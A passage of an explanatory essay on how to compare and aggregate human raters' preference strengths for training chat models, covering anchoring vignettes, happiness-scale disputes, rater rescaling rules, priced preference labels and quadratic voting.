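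Single ratings can also be very unstable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines ratings of how harmful prompts were, on a 100-point scale. Some raters gave scores more than 30 points apart to two prompts with the same meaning. One rated a mild description of animal abuse 100 and an explicitly graphic version 6. The researchers say no coherent view of harm could produce that pattern, though the rater may have briefly misread which end of the scale was which. Across their data, the difference between the two ratings in a pair had a standard deviation of about 15 points. Comparing how two people use a scale therefore requires many ratings from each of them.

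Grades differ from sliders, and MultiPref is probably the best dataset for testing them. Kaufmann and colleagues report that two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair, and that all four said whether their preference was clear or slight. The 227 raters made an average of about 184 judgments each, and each judgment can be compared with three other people's judgments of the same two responses. One could use this overlap to estimate whether a particular rater says "clearly better" when others say "slightly better".

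Most work on MultiPref has addressed other questions. Raj expected his method to give an improvement of about 18% on it and got 0.5%. He attributes the failure to the data, because his method assumes continuous scores and MultiPref has a few ordered grades, so the result is no evidence that its raters use the grades alike. The method in *RE-PO* (2025) estimates how reliable each of the 227 raters is at choosing, but a rater who calls every small difference "clearly better" could still pick the better response every time. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorts the reasons why raters disagreed in samples from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Raters wanted different lengths or formats, had different tastes, or disagreed about whether the model should have refused. These are reasons for preferring different responses, and they don't show whether two people who give the same response the same grade prefer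 it equally strongly.

None of this work directly tests whether different raters mean the same strength of preference by the same grade, and there may be no such test yet. The best evidence on whether people use ordered phrases in the same way comes from survey research.

### Anchoring vignettes

Amartya Sen has pointed out that the Indian state of Kerala has the highest literacy and longevity in the country and also by far the highest rate of reported illness. Bihar has poor medical care, low longevity and one of the lowest rates of reported illness. For the same diseases, people in the United States report more illness than people in Kerala. Judged by these reports alone, Bihar would be the healthiest of the three. Presumably, people with better schools and doctors expect better health and recognise more of their illnesses.

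King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, cite this example and propose a method for correcting such answers. They ask people to rate themselves and then to rate some imaginary people, described in short texts called anchoring vignettes. One of their surveys was about political voice:

1. Respondents say how much say they have in getting the government to address issues that interest them. They choose from five answers, from "no say at all" to "unlimited say".
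2. They use the same five answers to rate five imaginary people who all lack clean drinking water. Alison, at the top, supports an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem and is likely to win. Jane, in the middle, could vote for such a candidate but thinks the government is certain to win. Moses, at the bottom, can't vote and suffers in silence.
3. The researchers replace each respondent's answer about themselves with its position among their answers about the imaginary people, such as "below Moses", "equal to Moses" or "between Moses and the next person up".

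Suppose Ana says she has "a lot of say" and Jane has "unlimited say", while Ben says he has "little say" and Jane has "no say at all". Ana's answer about herself is higher than Ben's, but she ranks herself below Jane, while he ranks himself above Jane. Because Jane's situation is the same for both of them, the researchers conclude that Ben has more say than Ana.

In 2002 they tried this on 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 people in three Mexican ones. Mexicans had recently voted out the ruling party in an election widely regarded as fair, and China had nothing comparable. Yet the Chinese respondents reported more say in government than the Mexicans. In a standard statistical model that controlled for age, sex and education, the Chinese average was 0.67 standard deviations higher, but with the vignettes it was 0.36 lower. Chinese respondents chose "little say" over "no say at all"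 at a much lower level of actual influence than Mexican respondents did, and 40% of them rated their own say below that of Moses, a character in the vignettes.

King and colleagues also tested the method on eyesight because, unlike political voice, it can be measured independently. They asked people in China and Slovakia how much difficulty they had recognising someone across a road, and gave half of them an eye test. The Chinese respondents did clearly worse on the test. The uncorrected self-reports showed no difference between the countries, but after the correction the Chinese average was worse by 0.46 standard deviations. This is good evidence that the correction can recover a difference hidden by different standards, but it confirms only the direction of the correction, because the eye test and the survey model use different units.

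Their results also suggest that education affects how people use the top of a scale. In the survey on political voice, each extra year of education widened the step between "a lot of say" and "unlimited say" by about 2.7%, so ten extra years would widen it by about 31%. Education had no detectable effect on the other thresholds. If the same were true of grades, MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers might mean different things by "clearly better" even when they agree about everything else. But this result comes from one question asked in two countries, and Raj found no reliable effect of education among the PRISM participants.

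The method assumes that people use the words in the same way for themselves as for the characters, and that everyone understands a character's situation in the same way, apart from random error. The first assumption would fail if respondents who feel inferior to the characters need more influence before they say that they have "a lot of say". King and colleagues found a problem with the second when they tested questions about the health of someone who can run 20 kilometres. Some people in sub-Saharan Africa thought that anyone who would even consider running so far must be odd, if not mentally ill, and so less healthy than someone who could run only 5.

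The procedure is also hard to simplify. King and colleagues tried asking people which character was closest to them, but this worked less well, partly because people struggled to keep all the characters in mind. *Improving Anchoring Vignettes*, a later study of survey design, found that combining the vignettes and the self-rating in a single direct comparison produced inconsistent and less informative answers.

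A developer could use vignettes to compare how raters use grades, by describing a user and asking each rater to grade two responses on that user's behalf. Suppose Maya has to pay forty employees tonight, and one response gives her a payroll formula that works while the other gives her one that underpays everybody. If Ben calls the first "significantly better" for Maya and Ana calls it "better", Ben seems to use "significantly better" more freely. An ordinary pair of poems wouldn't work as an anchor for personal preferences, because Ben may like one of the poems more than Ana does, and that difference is what the developer is trying to measure. Ordinary pairs would work for grades of quality under shared guidelines, since both raters are judging the same thing.

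The second assumption is much harder to satisfy for strength of preference than for political voice or eyesight. Whether Moses can vote is a public fact, but raters have to imagine how much Maya minds the wrong formula, and they may take their own feelings as a guide. Suppose again that everything matters three times as much to Ben as to Ana, and that each of his thresholds is three times as high. If each imagines Maya feeling as they would, her loss seems three times as large to Ben as to Ana, and both call the working formula "significantly better". Their answers to the vignette would match, even though Ben's words stand for feelings three times as strong. Vignettes can therefore correct for different uses of words only as far as raters already agree on how much the described person cares.

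### The dispute over happiness scales

Economists who study happiness face a further problem, which would arise even if everyone used the words in the same way. In surveys, people typically say whether they are "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy", and researchers compare the averages of groups. But each phrase covers a range of feelings, and a group's average happiness depends on where its members fall within those ranges.

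Researchers usually assume that happiness follows a bell curve and find the curve that best fits each group's answers. In an example from the World Economic Forum (2014), two groups have the same number of people who are "not too happy", but group A has more who are "very happy". But under the fitted curves, group B is happier on average, with a mean of −0.14 compared with −0.18 for group A. The table below gives a more extreme case, with the thresholds between the three answers set at 0 and 1.

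| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Not too happy | 60% | 60% |
| Pretty happy | 20% | 30% |
| Very happy | 20% | 10% |
| Average on the fitted bell curve | −0.43 | −0.25 |
| Standard deviation | 1.70 | 0.97 |
| Average after stretching the top of the scale | 2.76 | 1.25 |

Group A's answers are more spread out, so its curve is wider. This makes the unhappy 60% much unhappier, which outweighs the extra "very happy" people. The last row replaces each person's value *h* with *e* to the power of *h*. This keeps everyone in the same order and category but enlarges differences at the top of the scale, and group A comes out far ahead. The answers are consistent with both the original and the transformed values.

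*The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2018) applies this argument to nine well-known findings, including those on marriage, disability and inflation. A ranking of two groups holds for every version of the scale only if nobody in the happier group chooses the lowest answer, nobody in the other group chooses the highest, and the happier group's share of top answers is at least as large as the other group's share of middle ones. None of the groups the paper compares meet these conditions.

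Some findings reverse more easily than others. One of the nine is the Easterlin paradox, the observation that average happiness in a country often fails to rise as people get richer. If happiness is assumed to follow a bell curve, its average in the United States fell slightly as income grew. Its spread also fell, so the result reverses if unhappy people differ from one another by more than a bell curve implies. Bond and Lang found that a moderate skew of this kind reversed the direction, but only a much stronger skew made the rise in happiness statistically distinguishable from zero.

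Bond and Lang also tested whether different groups use the answers in the same way. A question with three answers can't show this, since if men report more happiness than women, they might be happier or might have lower standards for saying so. With four or more answers, one can set the two lowest thresholds equal for both groups and check whether the others match too. They rejected the hypothesis that the thresholds match in every case they tested. Like the chains of "slightly better" steps described earlier, the test can show that two groups don't share all their thresholds, but not that they do. It also assumes that happiness follows a bell curve or a stretched version of one, so a rejection could mean that this assumption is wrong.

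The same argument applies to grades. In the earlier example, the sixty raters who slightly preferred poem A had a total strength of at most 90 and the forty who significantly preferred poem B had at least 120, so B was certain to win. But those totals depend on thresholds from a model that assumes a particular pattern of noise in raters' impressions. Suppose the real strength of a preference is the square root of the model's figure. Every rater would give the same grade, but the sixty could now total as much as 73 and the forty as little as 69, so A could win. The ranges therefore determine the winner only if the spacing of the thresholds reflects real strength.

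Defenders of happiness scales argue that differences in how people use the scale matter less than they seem to. The economists Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald found that a single number for how someone feels predicts what they do later, such as leaving a job or a partner, and that the relationship is close to a straight line. If the chance of leaving rises about as much between answers of 5 and 4 as between answers of 6 and 5, it seems arbitrary to suppose that the scale is extremely stretched. The finding is strong evidence that the numbers mean something, but weaker evidence that the steps of the scale are equal steps in feeling, because the chance of leaving needn't rise in proportion to misery. It also concerns averages over many people. If half of them used the scale in a stretched way, their answers would still predict whether they left, only less accurately, and a sum of the answers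 would still give those people too much weight.

Daniel Benjamin and colleagues have measured differences in scale use more directly, with questions meant to have the same objective answer for everyone. If two people rate the same thing differently, the difference must come from how they use the scale or from error. Benjamin's team found substantial differences in scale use, which were related to demographic characteristics, and correcting for them changed some results about well-being but not others. Like vignettes, these questions can show that Ben rates everything high, but not how strongly he feels.

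### Separating the three explanations

The simplest step is to have Ana and Ben grade the same pairs. If Ben's rate of "significantly better" falls from 40% to Ana's 10%, his earlier pairs were more lopsided than hers. Fifty shared pairs would be enough to tell 40% from 10%, but telling 15% from 10% would take several hundred. MultiPref's average of 184 judgments per rater is enough to find raters with very unusual habits, but not to estimate every rater's threshold precisely. The fixed set of pairs for checking whether standards drift from week to week could also be used for this comparison.

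If the difference remains on shared pairs, the next step is to have both of them grade responses for described users like Maya. The three explanations predict different results:

| | Ben saw more lopsided pairs | Ben uses the words more freely | Ben cares more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pairs, own preferences | Same grades as Ana | More extreme than Ana | More extreme than Ana |
| Same described users | Same grades as Ana | More extreme than Ana | Same grades as Ana |

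More than one explanation may be true, and then the size of each difference matters more than whether it exists. If Ben gives the top grade to 40% of the shared pairs and Ana gives it to 10%, while for the described users the figures are 25% and 10%, Ben's use of words explains part of the difference on the shared pairs but probably not all of it. Written rules like NVIDIA's reduce the part that comes from words. They also replace personal preference with a judgment of quality, so any difference that remains is not good evidence that Ben cares more.

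Even when Ana and Ben grade the same pairs, Ben may notice things that Ana misses, such as a bug in a script. Written justifications would show whether the two raters were grading the same difference. If Ana changes her grade after reading about the bug, the disagreement was about facts.

If Ben's grades match Ana's for the described users but are more extreme for his own preferences, this suggests that he cares more about these answers than she does. The evidence is reasonable if the difference is limited to certain subjects, such as programming, because a general habit with words or a general intensity of feeling would show up everywhere. If Ben's grades match Ana's on everything, he may still feel all of it three times as strongly, and no further pairs or vignettes would reveal this. This case is the hardest to diagnose and matters most to a utilitarian. The developer would have to look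 for evidence that doesn't depend on the grading words, such as what each of them would give up to get the answer they prefer.

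## Rescaling each rater's grades

A developer who can't find out how much Ana and Ben care can still put them on one scale by treating some feature of each rater's scores, such as the distance between the best and the worst, as equal for everybody. This rule requires no information beyond the scores, and it sets Ben's multiplier by stipulation rather than measurement.

Suppose Ana and Ben score the same five answers on a slider from 1 to 100. Ana finds three answers good and two bad. Ben thinks answer B is much better than the rest but keeps his scores between 40 and 60. The columns on the right show each answer's result under four rules.

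| Answer | Ana | Ben | Raw total | Equal range | Equal variance | Ranks only | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 44 | 134 | 1.20 | 0.66 | 5 | 0.6 |
| B | 20 | 60 | 80 | 1.13 | 0.87 | 5 | 0.6 |
| C | 80 | 46 | 126 | 1.18 | 0.65 | 6 | 1.2 |
| D | 70 | 45 | 115 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 10 | 40 | 50 | 0.00 | −2.38 | 0 | far below 0 |

Equal range subtracts each rater's lowest score and divides by the distance from lowest to highest:

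rescaled score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Both raters' scores now run from 0 to 1, and A wins narrowly. Economists call summing utilities on this scale relative utilitarianism. It uses the zero-one rule that Hausman thought a preference utilitarian would have to accept.

Equal variance subtracts each rater's average and divides by their standard deviation, a measure of how far their scores typically lie from that average:

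rescaled score = (score − average) / standard deviation

Ana's standard deviation is 32.6 and Ben's is 6.8. Ben's 60 is 1.9 standard deviations above his average, while Ana's 20 is only 1.0 below hers, so B wins.

A developer who uses only ranks might give an answer 4 points for first place, 3 for second, and so on. Answer C then wins because both raters ranked it second.

The ordinal model of Afsharrad and colleagues could also have separate thresholds for each rater. Each answer would still have one reward, but the reward at which Ana's score passes from 80 to 90 could differ from the one at which Ben's passes from 46 to 60. Fitted to the table, this model puts C first and ties A with B. With so few scores, the thresholds can fit any spacing, so only the order of each rater's scores affects the result. In a large dataset, scores on other answers would constrain the thresholds, and the model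 might learn that Ben gives a 60 only to answers that everyone else loves. Raj's slope and offset for each PRISM participant are a simpler version of the same correction.

Equal range and equal variance differ only in how much they multiply Ben's scores relative to Ana's. She prefers A to B by 70 points and he prefers B to A by 16, so A beats B as long as the multiplier is below 70/16, or about 4.4. Other features of the scores give other multipliers:

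| Feature treated as equal | Ana | Ben | Ben's multiplier | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from average to best | 36 | 13 | 2.8 | A |
| Distance from worst to best (range) | 80 | 20 | 4.0 | A |
| Standard deviation (variance) | 32.6 | 6.8 | 4.8 | B |
| Average gap between two answers | 44 | 8.4 | 5.2 | B |
| Distance from worst to average | 44 | 7 | 6.3 | B |
| Average distance from the median | 28 | 4.4 | 6.4 | B |

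Sen objected in 1970 that the zero-one rule was no fairer than other rules with the same kind of symmetry. His example was a rule that gives everyone's worst option 0 and makes each person's utilities add up to 1, which here amounts to equalising the distance from worst to average. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord quote this objection and try to answer it in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020).

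### Equal say

They propose choosing the rule that gives everyone equal say. They work mainly on a problem with the same structure, in which a person is unsure which moral theory is true and has to weigh what is at stake according to each, but they think the arguments also apply to comparisons between people.

A rater who gives all five answers the same score has no influence on the result. Every departure from these flat scores adds influence, so equal say could mean that everyone's scores are equally far from flat. A rater's five scores are a point in five-dimensional space, and the flat scores form a straight line in that space. The Euclidean distance from the point to the line is proportional to the standard deviation of the rater's scores, so on this definition equal say requires equal variance.

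Other definitions of distance give other rules. Adding up the differences across answers gives equal average distance from the median, and counting only the largest difference gives equal range. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary distance isn't obviously the right definition, and they add an argument from voting. If a little extra weight should be equally likely to change the winner whoever receives it, the average gap between two options must be the same for every voter. But voters also care how much better the new winner is, and equalising the expected gain leads back to equal variance. The researchers tentatively prefer equal variance because it is the only rule that both arguments support.

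Equal range has its own axiomatic defence. As d'Aspremont and Gevers explained, Arrow's independence condition stops a planner from using the spacing of each person's options. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, start from the idea that evidence of whose preference is stronger must come from how each person ranks the two options against other options. They weaken Arrow's conditions, mainly so that preference strength can count, and prove that the only remaining rule is to rescale everyone's risk-based utilities to run from 0 to 1 and add them. *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* derives the same rule from three axioms about how a planner trades one person's chances against another's. Under this rule, moving a percentage point of probability from Ana's worst outcome to her best counts the same as doing so for Ben.

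These theorems concern utilities measured by gambles, so they support rescaling slider scores only by analogy. They also aren't evidence that the distance from worst to best is as large for Ben as for Ana. A planner who doubts that the distances are equal can reject one of the axioms. According to *Fair Utilitarianism*, economists have criticised zero-one utilities almost as often as they have proposed them.

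### A rater with one overriding concern

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues object that equal range gives too much weight to anyone who sorts options into two groups. In their example, Sophie has 99% confidence in a version of utilitarianism whose best and worst outcomes are ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony. She has 1% confidence in a theory that forbids lying absolutely. A murderer comes to the door, and a lie would save her family. Under equal range, the lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as condemning ten billion people to agony is on the utilitarian one. Her 1% confidence in the absolutist theory is therefore enough to require her to tell the truth.

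Suppose one rater scores a hundred answers and finds half of them acceptable and half offensive, while another finds 99 equally good and one intolerable. Rescaling to equal range gives both raters a gap of 1 between good and bad. Rescaling to equal variance gives the first rater a gap of 2 standard deviations and the second a gap of about 10. Equal variance therefore lets a person with one overriding concern put nearly all their influence into it. Ben, who likes B far more than the other options, is a milder case.

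Whether this is desirable depends on why the rater objects. If the intolerable answer would have led them to take a dangerous dose, it seems right for their objection to carry great weight. But if it only contained a word they find mildly irritating, their objection would still outweigh the preferences of four raters of the other kind who wanted that answer, by 10 to 8.

### Exaggeration

Equal range and equal variance both cancel the simplest kind of exaggeration. If Ben moved all his scores twice as far from his average, either rule would divide by a number twice as large and undo the change. Exaggerating some scores more than others can still work, as Abram Demski explains in his essay *Comparing Utilities*.

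Equal range encourages raters to give every answer either their top or bottom score. If Ben scored every answer except B at 40, B's total would stay at 1.13 while A's fell from 1.20 to 1.00, so his favourite, B, would win. If everybody did this, the scores would only show which answers people approve of. Equal variance discourages this tactic. If Ana moved her three good answers to 100 and her two bad ones to 0, her standard deviation would rise so much that her rescaled gap between A and B would shrink from 2.15 to 2.04. Demski reports that equal variance removes the incentive to misreport if everyone has the same beliefs about how likely each outcome is.

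Jameson Quinn, a specialist in voting theory, told Demski that this assumption is far from true in practice and that the resulting strategic voting is particularly bad. In the table, for example, if Ana learned that the contest was between A and B, she could score A at 100, B at 0 and the others at 50. Her rescaled gap would grow to 3.16, and A would win. Quinn also argued that a voting method should be judged by how good its results are, and Demski came away thinking that equal range was probably better in practice. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by a researcher who worked on the problem with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, notes that no rule that respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator is immune to lying. The post also says that the search for a principled rule failed in a certain sense.

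Hired raters have little reason to lie to gain influence, since they seldom know how a developer will use their grades. Users have more reason to lie when a company trains its chatbot on their scores, because they use the result.

### What the rules remove

Suppose the five answers are about a drug that Ana takes, and Ben is merely curious. Her scores are spread over 80 points because of what could happen to her, and his over 20 because he minds so little. Rescaling to equal variance multiplies his scores by 4.8 and picks B, which Ana scored at 20. It would also pick B if Ben were the one taking the drug and gave the same scores because he disliked the ends of the slider, and then the correction would be a good one. Any rule that uses only scores must treat the two cases alike, because their scores are identical.

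The damage depends partly on how many decisions the rule covers. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call a rule narrow if it rescales afresh for each decision and broad if it rescales once over all the decisions a person might face. A broad rule lets Ana have more at stake in medical questions than in poems, as long as her overall spread equals Ben's. But it still erases differences in how much people care overall, so someone who hardly minds what a chatbot writes counts for as much as someone who depends on it for work and medical advice.

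A narrow rule is much worse for training data, which often contain only two responses to a prompt. Each rater's preferred response then gets a 1 and the other a 0, however strong the preference, so the rescaled totals only count how many raters prefer each response. These counts can also produce cycles. If Ana ranks three answers A, B, C, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and a third rater ranks them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every narrow rule of this kind produces such cycles. They prefer broad rules for this reason, and because narrow rules hide how much is at stake.

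A broad rule requires a person's scores for everything they might be shown. In practice, the developer has scores only for the responses the person saw, and which responses those were can change the result. If Ben had never seen E, his scores would span 16 points instead of 20. His multiplier under equal range would rise from 4 to 5, and B would beat A, although both raters think E is the worst answer. The developer could remove this source of error by having everyone score a common set of responses and measuring each person's range or variance on that set, but rescaling would still give an indifferent rater the same spread as a desperate one.

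Ranks also depend on which responses a rater saw, as in the earlier example of the third poem. But they protect against odd uses of the slider that dividing by one number can't correct, such as cramming every good answer between 90 and 95. They also discard the size of every gap, so Ben's 14-point preference for B over C counts the same as his one-point preference for C over D.

### How AI researchers rescale

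Kirk and colleagues rescaled each participant's PRISM scores to equal variance, using either the scores from the opening turn or all of them. The choice could matter, because responses in later turns were more alike, and a participant with many similar scores may have a smaller standard deviation and therefore more weight. The raw scores also have spikes at 1, 50 and 100. The spike at 50 comes from participants who didn't move the slider, and rescaling can't distinguish their scores from those of people who meant 50.

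A personalised model later trained on these data uses only the order of the scores. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 530 of the original participants compare it blind with three other chat models two years later. The personalised model learned from pairs of responses, each labelled with the person who had scored them and the response that person preferred, so Ana's 90 against 20 and Ben's 46 against 45 would be equally strong examples.

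The participants then rated and ranked the four models. The statistical analysis of the ratings gave each person a separate constant, which corrects for generous scoring but not for widely spread scores. Leaving spread uncorrected made little difference to the overall result, since ratings and rankings put the models in the same order. However, the ratings showed a lead of about 1.5 points for the personalised model over one trained on everyone's pooled preferences, and the final rankings did not. This small difference may be real but too fine for ranks to show. Even for the same person and the same conversations, the two measures put the same model first only 68.8% of the time, so much of the variation in such scores isn't due to differences in scale.

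*IKIWISI* (2025), a study of a tool for judging image-reading models, set out to correct for participants who rated generously and for those who used a narrow part of the scale. It subtracted each person's average and then rescaled everyone's ratings together into one common range. This corrects for generosity, but because each person's ratings were not stretched separately, someone who used a narrow part of the scale still has less influence than someone who used all of it.

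Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much they would pay to get the better of two responses, and divided each labeller's amounts by that person's standard deviation. They justify this with their result that multiplying every reward by the same factor leaves a preference unchanged. But dividing Ana's amounts by one number and Ben's by another can change which response has the higher total, as it did in the table. This matters less for them than for a utilitarian, because they are estimating only the developer's preference.

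They also checked the pooled amounts after rescaling, found a single peak with thin tails, and concluded that differences between labellers were not a problem in aggregate. This is weak evidence, because five bell curves with the same centre and very different widths also add up to a single peak. The thin tails are unsurprising, since dividing by each labeller's standard deviation gives everyone the same spread, however strongly they felt.

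### Measurement or fairness

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe three possible purposes for such rules, without choosing between them. A rule could be a claim that people's preferences actually have the same range or variance. It could be a fair way to limit the influence of someone whose preferences are far stronger than everybody else's. Or it could provide a usable common scale when there is no fact about whose preference is stronger.

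The rules are most defensible as measurements when raters judge quality under shared guidelines and see the same responses, because differences in spread then mostly reflect how they use the scale. For personal preferences, equal variance is still defensible as a best guess. A developer who knows nothing about Ana and Ben has no reason to expect one of them to care more, and their slider habits are poor evidence of who does. The guess may be roughly right for most people but badly wrong for the few with the most at stake, whom a utilitarian most needs to identify.

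Readers of Demski's essay pointed out that the case also depends on what utility is. One thought it more plausible to deny that utility can be compared between people if it means preference satisfaction than if it means happiness. It would be strange to claim that we can't compare the happiness of a man being tortured with that of a man enjoying *The Sopranos*. On the happiness view, there is a fact about how much each person gains or loses, and a rescaling rule can misrepresent it.

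The fairness reading doesn't depend on any such fact. Rescaling gives everyone the same amount of influence to distribute over the answers as they like, just as elections give everyone one vote without assuming that voters care equally. The idea suits people better than moral theories, because a critic could say, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge, that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. Rescaling also prevents a few people with extreme preferences, or extreme ways of reporting them, from deciding the outcome.

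But Ana could reasonably complain that it is unfair for her say over her own medicine to count no more than Ben's curiosity. Rescaling also gives an equal say only to the raters, so if a company hires mostly young English speakers, it does nothing for users outside that group. And a preference utilitarian who accepts the rule because it gives raters an equal say has replaced the sum of people's satisfaction with a kind of vote.

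How a developer should respond to new evidence depends on whether equal variance was meant as a measurement or as a fairness rule. Suppose vignettes and other tests convinced the developer that Ben cares three times as much as Ana about everything. If equal variance was meant as a measurement, it was mistaken, and the developer should triple Ben's rescaled scores. If it was meant as a fairness rule, Ben's weight should stay the same, just as nobody gets a second vote for caring more about an election. A utilitarian can therefore use equal weights only until there is better evidence of what each person has at stake.

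## Asking for money, points or time instead of grades

A rater gives up nothing by saying "significantly better", whereas asking how much they would pay shows what they would sacrifice. If Ana would pay $2 for short answers and Ben would pay $1 for long ones, the developer can compare the two amounts in dollars, but still has to ask whether a dollar means the same thing to Ana as to Ben. The same question applies to points from a fixed budget and to the seconds a rater spends on a choice.

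### Putting a price on a better answer

Whitfill and Slocum hired five people, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers who had rated language models before, to put prices on the difference between two responses. They collected more than 25,000 judgments on pairs of responses from Anthropic's data and from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For each pair, a rater chose the better response and typed the most they would be happy to spend to get it instead of the worse one. Raters said this took about 6 to 10% longer than only choosing. In part of the dataset, they valued each improvement against a reference improvement worth 1, so not all the values are in dollars.

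The published examples look sensible. A rater gave a value of 6.34 for replacing "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message, with a list of common data structures. The value was only 0.13 when both responses explained "nuclear family" accurately and the better one was more formal and informative.

The training method tries to make the reward gap equal to the stated amount, *w*:

loss = (r_preferred − r_other − w)²

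Suppose Ana would pay $3 to get poem A instead of poem B, and the reward model scores A one unit higher. The loss is (1 − 3)² = 4, and training widens the gap. If the gap were 5, the loss would also be 4, but training would narrow it. When several people price the same pair, the gap settles at the average of their amounts, as it does for regression on scores. In their experiments, Whitfill and Slocum used a version they wrote for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which replaces the reward model's gap with the reward gap implied by DPO.

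In the first experiment, raters compared two models that differed on only three prompts. They chose the better answer to each prompt, put a price on the difference, and then said which model they preferred overall. Whitfill and Slocum fitted a mixture of the two models to the three comparisons, once using the choices alone and once using the prices. A fit succeeded if the mixture gave more weight to the model the rater preferred. Across 401 cases, fits to prices succeeded 90.3% of the time and fits to choices 83.3%. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases, where prices succeeded 44 times and choices 16 times, with ties counted as a success for both.

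This is good evidence that one person's prices predict that person's overall judgment, but the test is easy because someone who has just priced three differences can more or less add them up before choosing a model. The researchers also tried several designs in a pilot and expanded this one after seeing promising results, so the result may look better than it would in a fresh test.

In the second experiment, a reward model acted as the rater, so every strength was known exactly. Training on the strengths gave an average reward 50% higher than training on the choices, with most of the advantage on pairs where the difference was large. This shows how much accurate strengths can improve training, but not whether people can supply them.

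The third experiment used the real prices to train a chat model of ordinary size. The table gives how often each version favoured the response that the rater had preferred, and how often each beat GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, in percent:

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on prices |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs count equally | 51.1 | 51.6 |
| Pairs weighted by stated price | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Pairs weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0 | 49.0 |
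| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8 | 47.2 |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7 | 55.6 |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8 | 5.9 |

Training on prices hardly changed how many pairs the model got right, but the model did better on expensive and substantive differences and worse on style, which is the aim of the method. The evidence for the size of the gain is weak, because Whitfill and Slocum report no error bars for these results and the accuracies vary a lot with the setting that controls how far the model may drift from the original. The model trained on prices led in price-weighted accuracy by 4 points at the setting in the table, 5 at a higher one and 28 at a lower one, where it reached 75.6%. Both versions scored almost the same on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

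The raters did not actually pay the amounts they stated. Whitfill and Slocum defend this by citing research in which real and hypothetical payments did not differ much. A rater who doubled every amount would also do no harm, because the researchers rescaled each rater's amounts. Overstating some amounts more than others could do harm, for example if people claimed they would pay more for accuracy than they really would because accuracy sounds worthy.

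Whitfill and Slocum use these prices only to estimate the developer's preference. But raters were asked what they themselves would be happy to spend, which is closer to what a preference utilitarian wants to know. A developer might therefore want to collect such amounts from a chatbot's users and add them up.

### What a dollar is worth to different people

Suppose an extra dollar matters five times as much to Ana, who earns $20,000 a year, as to Ben, who earns $100,000. As before, Ana loses 2 units of utility if the chatbot gives long answers, and Ben loses 1 if it gives short ones.

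| | Ana, for short answers | Ben, for long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Utility at stake | 2 | 1 |
| Utility of an extra dollar | 1 | 0.2 |
| Most they would pay | $2 | $5 |
| Payment × utility of a dollar | 2 | 1 |

If we add up the payments, long answers win by $5 to $2, even though short answers have the higher total utility. Ben offers more because he will miss the money less. In the Pell Grant example, asking the high-income customers and the low-income students for payments instead of grades could make the bias worse, because the students have less money to offer.

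Welfare economists usually respond by multiplying each payment by what a dollar is worth to the person offering it, as in the last row. They often assume that this value is inversely proportional to income, so a dollar is worth a fifth as much to someone with five times the income. Short answers win as long as a dollar is worth less than 40% as much to Ben as to Ana, so a rough range of plausible weights may be enough, as in Sen's example of Nero.

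But the weights are also interpersonal comparisons. To say that a dollar is worth five times as much to Ana, the economist has to assume that she and Ben would get the same satisfaction from the same income, which is again Robbins's assumption of equal capacity. If everything, including money, matters three times as much to Ben as the economist thinks, he will still offer $5, and the economist will still count it as 1 when it should count as 3. His payments can't reveal the mistake, because a person's payment is the ratio of two of their own utilities. Payments therefore can't determine Ben's multiplier, but unlike grades, they let a developer use incomes, which are public facts, as evidence about it.

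Whitfill and Slocum assume that utility is linear in money, so a $5 payment always represents a preference five times as strong as a $1 payment. This is reasonable for one person and small sums. *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025) cites a laboratory experiment by Castillo and Freer that gives the assumption some support. The assumption fails when the stakes are high, because someone who would give everything she owns to avoid a dangerous dose can't offer more, however much more she would lose by taking it.

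### Giving everyone the same budget

A developer could avoid the effect of unequal incomes by giving raters points instead of asking about money. Each rater might get 100 points to spread over a batch of questions about how the chatbot should behave, putting more on the questions that matter more to them. In elections, this is called cumulative voting. *Fair and Inclusive Participatory Budgeting* (2023) describes a survey in which people tried cumulative voting and a ranked ballot, then rated from one to ten how well each let them express their preferences. Cumulative voting scored 7.63 and ranking 6.06, and 75% preferred cumulative voting.

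People may like expressing strength this way, but a calculating voter wouldn't divide the points according to how much each question matters. If each point adds one vote and every vote is equally likely to change a result, the best plan is to put all 100 points on the question one cares about most and none on a question that matters almost as much.

Quadratic voting changes the price. According to *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (2014), voters buy votes at a cost equal to the square of the number they buy, and the sum of all the votes determines the outcome. One vote costs 1, two cost 4 and three cost 9, so each further vote costs more than the last. Suppose that a voter values winning at *U*, that each vote has a chance *p* of changing the result, and that the voter buys *v* votes:

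expected gain = p × U × v − v²

One more vote adds p × U to the first term and about 2v to the cost. The voter should keep buying until these are equal, which gives v = p × U / 2. If *p* is the same for everybody, each person's number of votes is proportional to how much they care, so the side with more at stake gets more votes.

For example, suppose short answers are worth 200 cents to Ana, long ones are worth 100 cents to Ben, and each vote has a 10% chance of changing the result. A vote is worth 20 cents to Ana and 10 cents to Ben. Ana buys ten votes, because her tenth costs 100 − 81 = 19 cents and her eleventh would cost 21. Ben buys five, because his fifth costs 9 cents and his sixth would cost 11. Short answers win by ten votes to five, the same ratio as the values.

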